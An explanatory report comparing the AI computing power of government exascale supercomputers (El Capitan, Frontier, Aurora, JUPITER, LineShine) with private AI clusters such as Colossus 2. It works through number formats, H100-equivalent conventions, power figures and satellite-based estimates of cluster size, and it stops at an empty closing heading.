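# Government exascale supercomputers and private AI clusters: how their AI computing power compares

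## The machines and the units used to compare them

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors, connected by a fast network, that work together on one problem. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers, now every June and November, by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Five machines, all run by public bodies, currently sustain at least one exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) on HPL. The top ten did not change between June and November 2026 (TOP500, 2026).

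The largest AI computers belong to companies, and hardly any of them are on the TOP500 list. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits. It estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is unranked, has the computing power of about 1.1 million NVIDIA H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company. It has about a fiftieth of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's Atlanta site.

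Part of the explanation is that entering the list is voluntary. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that running HPL takes a machine and its engineers away from work that earns money. Companies also like to hide the size of their largest systems from competitors. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, an article on John D. Cook's website, suggests that a cluster may have plenty of arithmetic capacity but lack the network or the stability for a good score. Companies seldom give a reason, so outsiders can't tell which applies. The Next Platform (2025) names the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications and China's national laboratories among the public institutions that also stay off the list.

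The other part of the explanation is that the HPL test measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A comparison of the two kinds of machine therefore has to consider first what each is for, and then the units.

### Who owns the machines and who uses them

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It is used mainly to simulate those weapons, which the United States no longer tests by exploding them. It took first place on the TOP500 in November 2024.

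In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to pass one exaFLOP/s. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, passed the same mark in May 2024. The Department of Energy owns both machines, and both serve open science. Epoch AI lists Frontier's users as government, academia and industry.

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, serves European researchers under the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its partner states buy supercomputers. According to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), it became the first machine outside the United States to reach one exaFLOP/s in that month's list.

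LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a design that uses only ordinary processors, without the accelerators (chips for massively parallel arithmetic) that do most of the computing in the other four machines. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) relays early reports that LineShine also contains no foreign processors.

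Ownership is more tangled on the private side, because the company that buys the chips is often not the one that trains models on them. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately. As of mid-2026 the entries for six of the best-known sites were these:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
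| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, rent chips and own none of those at these sites. The column of owners is more certain than the column of users, because rental arrangements for a given site are often secret, as Epoch AI warns in its *Methodology*. Epoch AI marks even Google DeepMind, Google's own laboratory, as a speculative user of Google's site in Omaha.

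A TOP500 entry and a "data center" as Epoch AI defines it are different kinds of things, and no choice of units will fix that mismatch. A TOP500 entry is one machine that has run one job across its processors. Epoch AI's data center is a group of buildings with a shared owner or operator, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometres apart, which may or may not be networked together. A private site's total is therefore an upper limit on the computing power a single training run there could use. Pilz and colleagues use a stricter definition, a single campus, but they too had trouble establishing from public reports how the chips connect.

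### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. It has a sign bit, some bits for the exponent and some for the fraction (also called the mantissa), and for most values it stands for

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The exponent bits determine the range, meaning how large or small a number the format can represent. The fraction bits determine the accuracy, meaning how close together neighbouring values are. With a fixed number of bits, the designer of a format can increase the range only by reducing the accuracy, and vice versa.

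| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, fraction | Largest value | Accuracy in decimal digits | Nearest value to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 1, 11, 52 | about 10^308 | 16 | 0.3333333333333333 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 1, 8, 23 | about 3 × 10^38 | 7 | 0.33333334 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 3 | 0.33325 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3 × 10^38 | 2 | 0.33398 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1 | 0.34375 |
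| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | under 1 | 0.3125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | under 1 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 is more precise, while BF16 covers the full range of FP32. BF16 suits neural networks because an overflow does more harm to them than a small rounding error. The two versions of FP8 involve the same trade-off, with E4M3 offering more precision and E5M2 a wider range. The cloud provider General Compute describes E4M3 as the format for a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and activations (the intermediate results), and E5M2 as the format for gradients, the corrections computed during training, which vary over many orders of magnitude. FP4 has only fifteen distinct values, so it is unusable unless chips and software attach a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers.

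Simulations of nuclear weapons and the climate need precise numbers. Training a neural network tolerates much coarser ones because it consists of many small, noisy adjustments, so developers have steadily reduced the precision they use. Pilz and colleagues trace the shift from 32-bit numbers, which were standard until the 2010s, to 16-bit numbers late in that decade and then partly to 8-bit ones. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, but this is an informed judgement because companies rarely publish the precision they use.

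### Why one chip has several peaks

The dense peak of a chip is the highest rate it could theoretically reach, with every arithmetic unit busy on every clock cycle. Shorter number formats generally allow a higher peak, for two reasons. The circuit that multiplies two fractions grows roughly with the square of their length, so many small multipliers fit in the space of one large one. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move, so the same wires can carry more of them to the arithmetic units.

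A third reason is that since 2017 the chip's designers have added special units for multiplying matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, and have devoted much of the chip to the formats that AI uses. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, Epoch AI lists 78 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) for FP16 in the general-purpose units and 310 in the tensor cores, about four times as many at the same precision.

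Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the rule that peak rates usually scale inversely with the width of the format, so half the bits means twice the speed. This works well from 16 bits to 8. It fails badly across the line that separates scientific from AI arithmetic, as NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 make plain. The right-hand column divides one exaFLOP/s by the rate of a single chip:

| Arithmetic on the H100 | Peak per chip, teraFLOP/s | H100s in "one exaFLOP/s" |
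|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose units | 34 | 29,400 |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 14,900 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores, dense | 989 | 1,010 |
| FP8, tensor cores, dense | 1,979 | 505 |
| FP8, tensor cores, sparse | 3,958 | 253 |

From FP64 to FP16 in the tensor cores, the numbers are a quarter as wide and the chip is fifteen times as fast.

The last row of the table assumes that at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a matrix are zero, which lets the tensor cores skip them and finish in half the time. Vendors therefore quote a sparse peak that is twice the dense one. Most models do not have zeros in this pattern, and Epoch AI halves such figures before using them. NVIDIA's table for the H100 gives only the sparse rates for its low-precision formats, so copying them directly overstates the chip's dense peak by a factor of two.

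Depending on the row used, an "exaflop machine" could contain anywhere from 253 to 29,400 H100s, so "exaflops" means very little without a stated precision. NAND Research, an analyst firm, reports that a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, Google's accelerator for training, delivers 121 exaFLOP/s in FP4. El Capitan, until recently the world's top supercomputer, scored 1.809 exaFLOP/s on HPL. The pod's figure is a theoretical rate on 4-bit numbers and El Capitan's is a measured rate on 64-bit numbers, so dividing one by the other does not show that the pod is 67 times as fast. Differences between low precisions also matter. Google Cloud states that FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, which would put the same pod at about 60 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

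Pilz and colleagues give a clearer example, with both machines measured on the same scale. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are close on HPL, the benchmark used for TOP500 rankings, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaFLOP/s. Their peaks in 8-bit arithmetic are 29 and 4.3 exaFLOP/s, a ratio of nearly seven to one that TOP500 rank barely reflects. Eagle's peak is higher because it has H100s, while Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips built for low precision.

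### Peak and sustained throughput

No machine runs at its peak for long, because its processors have to wait for data from memory, results from other processors, or a failed part to come back online. Sustained throughput is the rate a machine achieves on a real job or benchmark, and utilisation is that rate divided by the dense peak at the same precision.

HPL makes it relatively easy to approach peak speed because it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, but LineShine still reached only 80 percent of its theoretical 2.736 exaFLOP/s. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives a peak of 2.821 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan, so its HPL score is 64 percent of its peak. Comparing one machine's peak with another's sustained rate can therefore introduce an error of 50 percent or more, even at the same precision. The estimates for private clusters are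 all peaks, so the fair comparison is with a public machine's peak at the same precision, which the TOP500 does not list.

### IT power and facility power

Electric power needs the same care, because people measure it at four different levels. Epoch AI works through them for a site with NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Suppose the AI chips themselves draw 1,000 watts:

- The servers around them, with ordinary processors, memory and internal connections, bring this to 1,530 watts.
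- Network switches and management computers between the servers bring it to about 1,740 watts. This is IT power, the power available to all the computing hardware.
- Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion bring it to about 2,440 watts, the facility power.

The last step, converting between facility power and IT power, is the least certain. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of facility to IT power of 1.4 for most companies and 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, whose buildings are more efficient. It estimates that the 96 sites it tracks have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power in total, a ratio of 1.3. A company that announces a "one-gigawatt" data center without further detail could mean either IT power or facility power.

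These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The TOP500 instead records average power draw during the benchmark. For machines where Pilz and colleagues had both peak and benchmark power, the peak was on average 1.5 times the benchmark figure. Applying that factor would raise LineShine's 42.2 megawatts to about 63. Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle's IT power at 1,037 megawatts, so the correction reduces the ratio of New Carlisle's power to LineShine's from about 25 to 16. The corrected ratio is rough because 1.5 is an average over other machines, but it is closer to a like-for-like comparison.

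### The H100-equivalent

Because machines contain different chips, analysts often convert each machine's capacity into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak low-precision rate by the peak rate of one H100. There are two ways to do the division, and their results can differ by a factor of two.

**16-bit convention:** the machine's dense 16-bit peak ÷ (0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s), the dense 16-bit peak of one H100.

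Under the **8-bit convention**, a machine's computing power in H100 equivalents is its highest dense peak at 32, 16 or 8 bits divided by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the dense 8-bit peak of one H100.

Most recent AI chips, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so their H100-equivalent count is the same in either. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI estimates 3.93 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives 199,000 H100-equivalents. The same calculation gives about 14,700 for Eagle and 769,000 for Microsoft's Atlanta site, hence the ratio of one to fifty.

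The choice between the 16-bit and 8-bit conventions does matter for a machine like Frontier, whose chips run no faster at 8 bits. Its peak is 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second at either precision. That equals about 14,600 H100s under the 16-bit convention and 7,283 under the 8-bit convention, which Epoch AI used in a now-retired database of GPU clusters. The second figure is lower because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

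Both figures are correct, and which to use depends on the question. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit performance by default because few developers trained in 8 bits in the early 2020s, so counting 8-bit rates would make the machines of those years that supported them look more powerful than they were in practice. That makes 16-bit performance the better basis for a history. The lower figure is more realistic for comparing what a developer could do today with Frontier and what a rival could do by training in 8 bits on H100s. Epoch AI's current estimates of private sites use dense 8-bit rates, so comparing them with a 16-bit figure for Frontier would make the gap look half as large.

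Chip names can also cause a twofold error. NVIDIA's GB200 contains two B200 GPUs, so a news report of "50,000 GB200s" may mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean the smaller number, but it checks each case against other evidence.

Even when the precision and chip count are right, H100-equivalents measure only theoretical computing power and leave out memory, networking and software. NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but according to Pilz and colleagues it performs comparably on some inference work (running a finished model) because of its fast memory. They also cite SemiAnalysis's assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite a higher theoretical peak, which they attribute to software. The MI300X example is directly relevant to public machines,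 several of which use AMD chips.

The unit will also become outdated, because both conventions stop at 8 bits and so don't count the FP4 hardware in the newest chips. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* gives some idea of how long that omission can remain harmless for training. Once developers train mainly in 4 bits, the 8-bit convention will overstate the performance of older machines relative to newer ones, as the 16-bit convention now does for Frontier.

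## What chip specifications say about the public machines

El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER do most of their computing on accelerators. Their chip counts and the vendors' data sheets are public, so anyone can calculate their peak speeds at low precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the peaks range from about 15,000 H100-equivalents for Frontier to 54,000 for Aurora. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses for private sites, the four together have at most 131,000 H100-equivalents, about 12 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2. LineShine, the fifth exascale machine, has no accelerators, so the method does not apply to it.

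The calculation is a single multiplication:

machine's peak = number of accelerators × dense peak of one accelerator

A chip's dense peak is its number of compute units, multiplied by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle and by the clock speed. According to AMD, which makes the MI250X accelerator used in Frontier, the chip has 220 compute units. Each completes 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle, which comes to 383 teraFLOP/s at the chip's highest clock speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 GHz). A chip that slows down to stay within its power limit has a lower peak than its data sheet suggests, and for Aurora this could change the ranking.

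### El Capitan, step by step

El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which combines a GPU and ordinary processor cores in one package. LLNL, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, lists 11,520 nodes (individual servers) with four MI300As each, or 46,080 in all. AMD (2025) gives each chip a dense 16-bit peak of 980.6 teraFLOP/s. The rest is arithmetic:

46,080 × 980.6 × 10^12 = 4.52 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 45.2 exaFLOP/s

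4.52 × 10^19 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 45,700 H100-equivalents

The MI300A also doubles its speed at 8 bits, so one MI300A is worth almost exactly one H100 under either convention.

Many descriptions of El Capitan instead give 44,544 chips, which was correct when the machine first appeared on the TOP500 list in November 2024. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, lists 87 cabinets for that version, and LLNL now lists 90, with 512 chips in each. LLNL's *Reference Systems* mixes the two versions, giving 11,520 nodes but only 44,544 chips. The current TOP500 entry lists 11,340,000 "cores", counting 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units per chip, which works out to exactly 45,000 chips. These differences hardly matter here, since even the lowest count gives about 44,200 H100-equivalents.

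A more serious discrepancy is in chip speed. LLNL gives El Capitan a half-precision peak of 18.2 exaFLOP/s, only 40 percent of what AMD's figure implies. If LLNL's figure is right, the machine has about 18,500 H100-equivalents. LLNL does not explain the figure, and another entry in the same table gives some reason to distrust it. The table lists a single-precision peak of 3.8 exaFLOP/s for the system, but LLNL's own rate per chip, 122.6 teraFLOP/s, implies 5.6 exaFLOP/s. The double-precision total does agree with AMD's rate for the general-purpose units once the processor cores are included. AMD's data sheet therefore looks like the better basis, and using it also allows a comparison with the other machines on similar terms.

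### The four machines side by side

The table below applies the same calculation to the other three machines. Peaks are dense and in exaFLOP/s, except that the 8-bit peaks of Frontier and Aurora count operations on whole numbers. The power column shows the average draw during the HPL benchmark, from TOP500 (2026).

| | El Capitan | Frontier | Aurora | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 46,080 AMD MI300A | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 23,536 NVIDIA GH200 |
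| FP64 peak | 5.65 | 3.68 | 3.34 | 1.58 |
| 16-bit peak | 45.2 | 14.7 | 53.5 | 23.3 |
| 8-bit peak | 90.4 | 14.7 | 106.9 | 46.6 |
| H100-equivalents, 16-bit convention | 45,700 | 14,900 | 54,100 | 23,500 |
| H100-equivalents, 8-bit convention | 45,700 | 7,400 | 54,000 | 23,500 |
| Power, megawatts | 29.7 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 15.8 |

The FP64 row differs from the peaks that TOP500 publishes because it uses the fastest double-precision units on each chip. On the AMD and NVIDIA chips these are the matrix units, which are about twice as fast as the general-purpose ones. They belong in the calculation because machines can use them on HPL. JUPITER must have done so, since it scored 1.000 exaFLOP/s and the general-purpose units on its 23,536 chips could reach only 0.80.

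TOP500 lists El Capitan's peak as 2.82 exaFLOP/s, which is close to the rate of its general-purpose units alone. The machine's HPL score is 64 percent of that peak, but 33 percent of the peak of the matrix units in its 45,000 chips. TOP500's peak for JUPITER works out to 52 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is between NVIDIA's two double-precision rates of 34 and 67. Percentages of peak based on TOP500's figures therefore cannot be compared between machines.

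The ranking of the machines also changes with precision. JUPITER has less than half of Frontier's FP64 peak, but 1.6 times its 16-bit peak and more than three times its 8-bit peak.

### Frontier under the two conventions

TOP500's core total also gives a chip count for Frontier. Each Frontier node has one 64-core processor and four MI250Xs with 220 compute units each, or 944 cores if each compute unit counts as one. Dividing the listed 9,066,176 cores by 944 gives exactly 9,604 nodes, or 38,416 MI250Xs. Epoch AI's older figure of 7,283 H100-equivalents corresponds to 37,632 chips, about 2 percent fewer.

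AMD's (2024) comparison of its accelerators lists FP8 as unavailable on the MI250X and gives the same speed, 383 trillion operations per second, for 8-bit integers and 16-bit numbers. Storing a model in 8 bits on Frontier would therefore save memory but not speed up the arithmetic. This is why Frontier's count of H100-equivalents halves under the 8-bit convention.

El Capitan has only 20 percent more accelerators than Frontier but three times the 16-bit peak, mostly because its chip, the MI300A, is newer. Each compute unit in the MI300A does twice as many 16-bit operations per cycle as one in Frontier's chip, the highest clock speed is 24 percent higher, and there are 4 percent more units. Together these make the chip's 16-bit peak 2.6 times as high. Its FP64 peak is only 28 percent higher, so the largest gains were in the formats that AI uses, even though AMD sells the chip for scientific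 computing.

### Whether Aurora or El Capitan is ahead

Epoch AI names El Capitan as the largest public machine for AI, but Aurora's 16-bit peak in the table is 18 percent higher. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora System Overview* lists 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs in all. That count is not in doubt, but the GPUs' clock speed is uncertain.

Intel does not give a 16-bit peak in its technical overview of the Max 1550, but it provides most of what the calculation needs. The chip has 128 cores, each of which completes 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*, put the clock speed at up to 1.6 GHz, which gives

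128 × 4,096 × 1.6 × 10^9 = 839 teraFLOP/s per chip

and 53.5 exaFLOP/s for the machine. Allen and colleagues add that the clock can drop to keep the chip within its power limit. Intel rates the liquid-cooled version of the chip at 600 watts, while in Aurora the GPUs have a sustained design power of 500. Lockwood lists a base clock of 0.9 GHz. Since the peak is proportional to the clock speed, the uncertainty is large:

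| Clock speed of Aurora's GPUs | 16-bit peak, exaFLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 GHz (maximum) | 53.5 | 54,100 |
| 1.35 GHz (level with El Capitan) | 45.2 | 45,700 |
| 0.95 GHz (implied by TOP500's FP64 peak) | 31.7 | 32,000 |
| 0.9 GHz (base) | 30.1 | 30,400 |

The 0.95 GHz row is derived from TOP500's FP64 (double-precision) peak for Aurora, 1.98 exaFLOP/s. Each of Aurora's GPUs completes 32,768 double-precision operations per cycle, so that peak corresponds to a clock of at most 0.95 GHz. At 1.6 GHz, the peak would be 3.34 exaFLOP/s. TOP500 evidently used a clock close to the base clock for Aurora, whereas its peak for El Capitan matches AMD's highest clock.

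Allen and colleagues report that one Aurora node reached 145 teraFLOP/s on HPL within a power limit of 4 kilowatts. That is 46 percent of the 315 teraFLOP/s peak for six GPUs at 1.6 GHz, and communication between nodes could not have slowed a single-node run. The result is consistent with a clock well below the maximum, although HPL loses some time for other reasons. It is indirect evidence for AI work, because 16-bit operations run in the matrix units, which may draw a different amount of power.

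El Capitan's figure has the same weakness, since AMD assumes the MI300A's highest clock of 2.1 GHz. During HPL, El Capitan drew about 660 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the network and other measured equipment, while AMD's maximum for the liquid-cooled chip alone is 760 watts. El Capitan's chips were therefore not drawing their full power either, and they may not hold 2.1 GHz under every load.

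Aurora's specified 16-bit peak is higher than El Capitan's, but El Capitan is probably as fast or faster in practice. Clock-speed readings from both machines during 16-bit work would settle which is faster.

El Capitan has a clearer lead in 8-bit training. Intel lists 8-bit integer arithmetic for the Max 1550 but no FP8, and describes the integer format as useful for running a finished model but not for training one. Aurora's 54,000 H100-equivalents under the 8-bit convention depend entirely on integer operations. A developer who needs floating-point numbers would have to use 16 bits, and Aurora would then equal 27,000 H100s running in FP8, even at its maximum clock. El Capitan's figure stays at 45,700 because the MI300A supports FP8. Without integer arithmetic, the total for the four machines falls from 131,000 to about 104,000.

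### JUPITER's "AI exaflops"

JUPITER's chip, the GH200, joins an NVIDIA processor to an H100 GPU. Each node has four GH200s, each with 72 processor cores and 132 GPU units (von St. Vieth, 2025, *JUPITER*). TOP500 counts both as cores, so its total of 4,801,344 corresponds to 23,536 chips in 5,884 nodes, slightly fewer than the "around 24,000" given in most announcements. Since each GH200 contains one H100, JUPITER has about 23,500 H100-equivalents under either convention. When JUPITER was still being planned, Lockwood compared it with Meta's clusters of 24,000 H100s. Europe's largest public machine is thus about the size of one of those clusters, which are far smaller than today's largest private sites.

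Announcements have given JUPITER at least three different AI speeds: more than 90, more than 70 and more than 40 exaFLOP/s.

ParTec, one of the companies that built JUPITER, quotes a technical overview from Jülich that gives the machine "more than 90 ExaFLOP/s theoretical 8-bit computing power". NVIDIA used the same number for AI training, according to Data Centre Solutions' *NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchip powers JUPITER*. The number matches the machine's peak with sparsity. NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s per chip in FP8 with sparsity, which comes to 93.2 exaFLOP/s for 23,536 chips. Because the figure assumes sparsity, it is not a realistic ceiling for ordinary training.

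JUPITER's FP8 peak without sparsity is 1,979 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 46.6 exaFLOP/s in total. This fits the "more than 40" reported at the machine's launch in insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). The launch statement does not specify a precision, so the figure could also refer to the 16-bit peak with sparsity, which is also 46.6 exaFLOP/s. Slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025) resolve this by giving more than 40 exaFLOP/s for FP8.

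An earlier set of slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre gives more than 70 exaFLOP/s in FP8, which matches neither total. That figure must include sparsity, because it exceeds JUPITER's dense peak by half. Jülich may have used NVIDIA's figure for the slower version of the H100, which fits into a standard server slot. That card is rated at 3,026 teraFLOP/s in sparse FP8, so 24,000 of them would reach 72.6 exaFLOP/s. Jülich may instead have assumed a reduced clock speed.

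NVIDIA's announcement also called JUPITER, then still under construction, the world's most powerful AI system. That claim does not hold against El Capitan as it now stands. El Capitan's 8-bit peak would be 181 exaFLOP/s with sparsity, against JUPITER's 93, and is 90 without sparsity, against JUPITER's 47. Intel made a similar claim for its own machine in *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI* (May 2024), six months before El Capitan joined the TOP500 list. NVIDIA still expected more than 90 exaflops of "AI performance" from JUPITER in ICTbusiness' later *NVIDIA Powers Europe’s Fastest Supercomputer*.

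### Electric power

TOP500 publishes energy efficiency as well as speed, and dividing one by the other gives the power. For El Capitan:

(1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s) ÷ (60.94 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt) = 29.7 million watts

LLNL puts the machine's peak power at 36.0 megawatts, or 0.4 megawatts per cabinet, which is 21 percent higher than this average. That margin is smaller than the 50 percent that Pilz and colleagues found on average. The 36-megawatt figure is the better one to compare with the capacity of a private site.

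Aurora's 38.7 megawatts understates the full machine's draw because, according to Intel, the HPL run used 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes. At the sustained limit of 4 kilowatts per node, the full set of nodes alone would need 42.5 megawatts. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists JUPITER's 15.8 megawatts as a "Level 1" measurement, the least demanding of the list's three grades of power measurement.

Under the 16-bit convention, El Capitan draws about 650 watts per H100-equivalent, JUPITER about 670 and Aurora at least 715. Frontier draws 1,650 watts, or 3,300 under the 8-bit convention. Frontier is nearly as efficient as El Capitan on the double-precision HPL test (55 versus 61 gigaFLOP/s per watt), so its high power use per H100-equivalent comes from its older chip's weak low-precision arithmetic. The figures per H100-equivalent are only rough comparisons, because they combine power measured during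 HPL with a theoretical low-precision peak.

### Memory, networks and missing nodes

A chip can work at its peak rate only if numbers reach it fast enough. The MI300A can read 5.3 terabytes per second from its memory and perform 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so to reach its peak it has to do 185 operations for every byte it reads. The number of operations per byte depends on the calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* numbers on a side takes 2*n*³ operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*² bytes, so the chip does at most *n*/3 operations per byte. Memory therefore limits the speed unless the matrices have at least about 555 numbers on a side. For JUPITER's GPUs, with 4 terabytes per second, the threshold is about 740.

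Large matrix multiplications in training easily pass these thresholds. Running a finished model for one user at a time falls short of them because it mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte it reads. At that ratio, the MI300A would reach about 5.3 teraFLOP/s, or half a percent of its peak. Serving many users at once raises the rate because the chip can reuse each weight it reads.

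The network between nodes is slower still. Each El Capitan node can send 100 gigabytes per second, or 25 per chip, which is about 1/200 of the chip's memory speed. JUPITER also has 25 gigabytes per second per chip, and Aurora has 33. If each chip holds a copy of a model with 10 billion weights and must send a 16-bit correction for each weight after a training step, it sends 20 gigabytes. This takes an MI300A 0.8 seconds, during which it could perform 780 trillion operations at its peak rate. Software can hide some of this delay by computing during the transfer, but how much depends on the model and the programmers.

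A peak also assumes that every chip is available. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists 11,424 of El Capitan's 11,520 nodes as available for ordinary jobs, and the core total on the TOP500 list corresponds to 11,250 nodes. Aurora's record run left out 13 percent of the machine, which would reduce its 16-bit peak from 53.5 to 46.5 exaFLOP/s, almost equal to El Capitan's full peak.

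## Estimates of private clusters and of the gap since 2019

Owners of private clusters seldom publish how many chips they have installed, so outsiders can't multiply a chip count by a peak speed as they can for El Capitan. Instead, Epoch AI usually estimates how much electric power a site can deliver to its computers, then works out how many chips that power would run. It now puts the largest private site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, about 32 times El Capitan's total of about 45,700.

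These estimates go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER together equaled 12 percent of that estimate, but they equal only 9 percent of the current one.

### From cooling fans to chip counts

Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has visible cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Construction permits often include the number of generators and the planned number of buildings.

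The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found announcements that did not match the activity visible in satellite images. It drew on two case studies, one of them the Colossus site in Memphis. These mismatches are a good reason not to rely on companies alone.

Cooling equipment is useful because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from such features as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is a short calculation:

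IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one building on Google's Omaha site. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

The model depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook a set of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

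When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers a second method:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 adds the network switches and management computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows both methods at work on one site. SpaceX states in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, that the first cluster there has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI reads this as the power of the servers. It counts each processor as 2.53 H100s, so

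110,000 × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100-equivalents

210 megawatts × 1.14 ≈ 239 megawatts of IT power

Satellite images showed 121 chillers a month before Epoch AI believes this cluster started up. That is enough to cool about 200 megawatts, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

The site had grown to 440,000 chips and 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The filing mentions the second half of those chips only as a planned expansion. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceX had carried out the expansion, based on evidence that the cooling equipment could by then support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900.

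### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI believes its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Its current estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts, which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be.

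The model cannot be used at some sites. Amazon cools its New Carlisle buildings directly with outside air, so there are no large fans to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) tracks roofs and generators, and assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. The method has passed one good test. Epoch AI had concluded that seven buildings were running by June 2025. This fits an October statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were operating in Indiana.

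Meta's Prometheus may be the hardest of the large sites to estimate. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes a mix of weatherproof tents, ordinary buildings and rented space in shared data centers, and outsiders can easily mistake one kind of computing for another. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that one tent and five buildings it had counted were not part of the AI site. Epoch AI then cut its estimate of the site's planned final size from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million (*Changelog*, 2026).

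### The largest sites at the end of 2026

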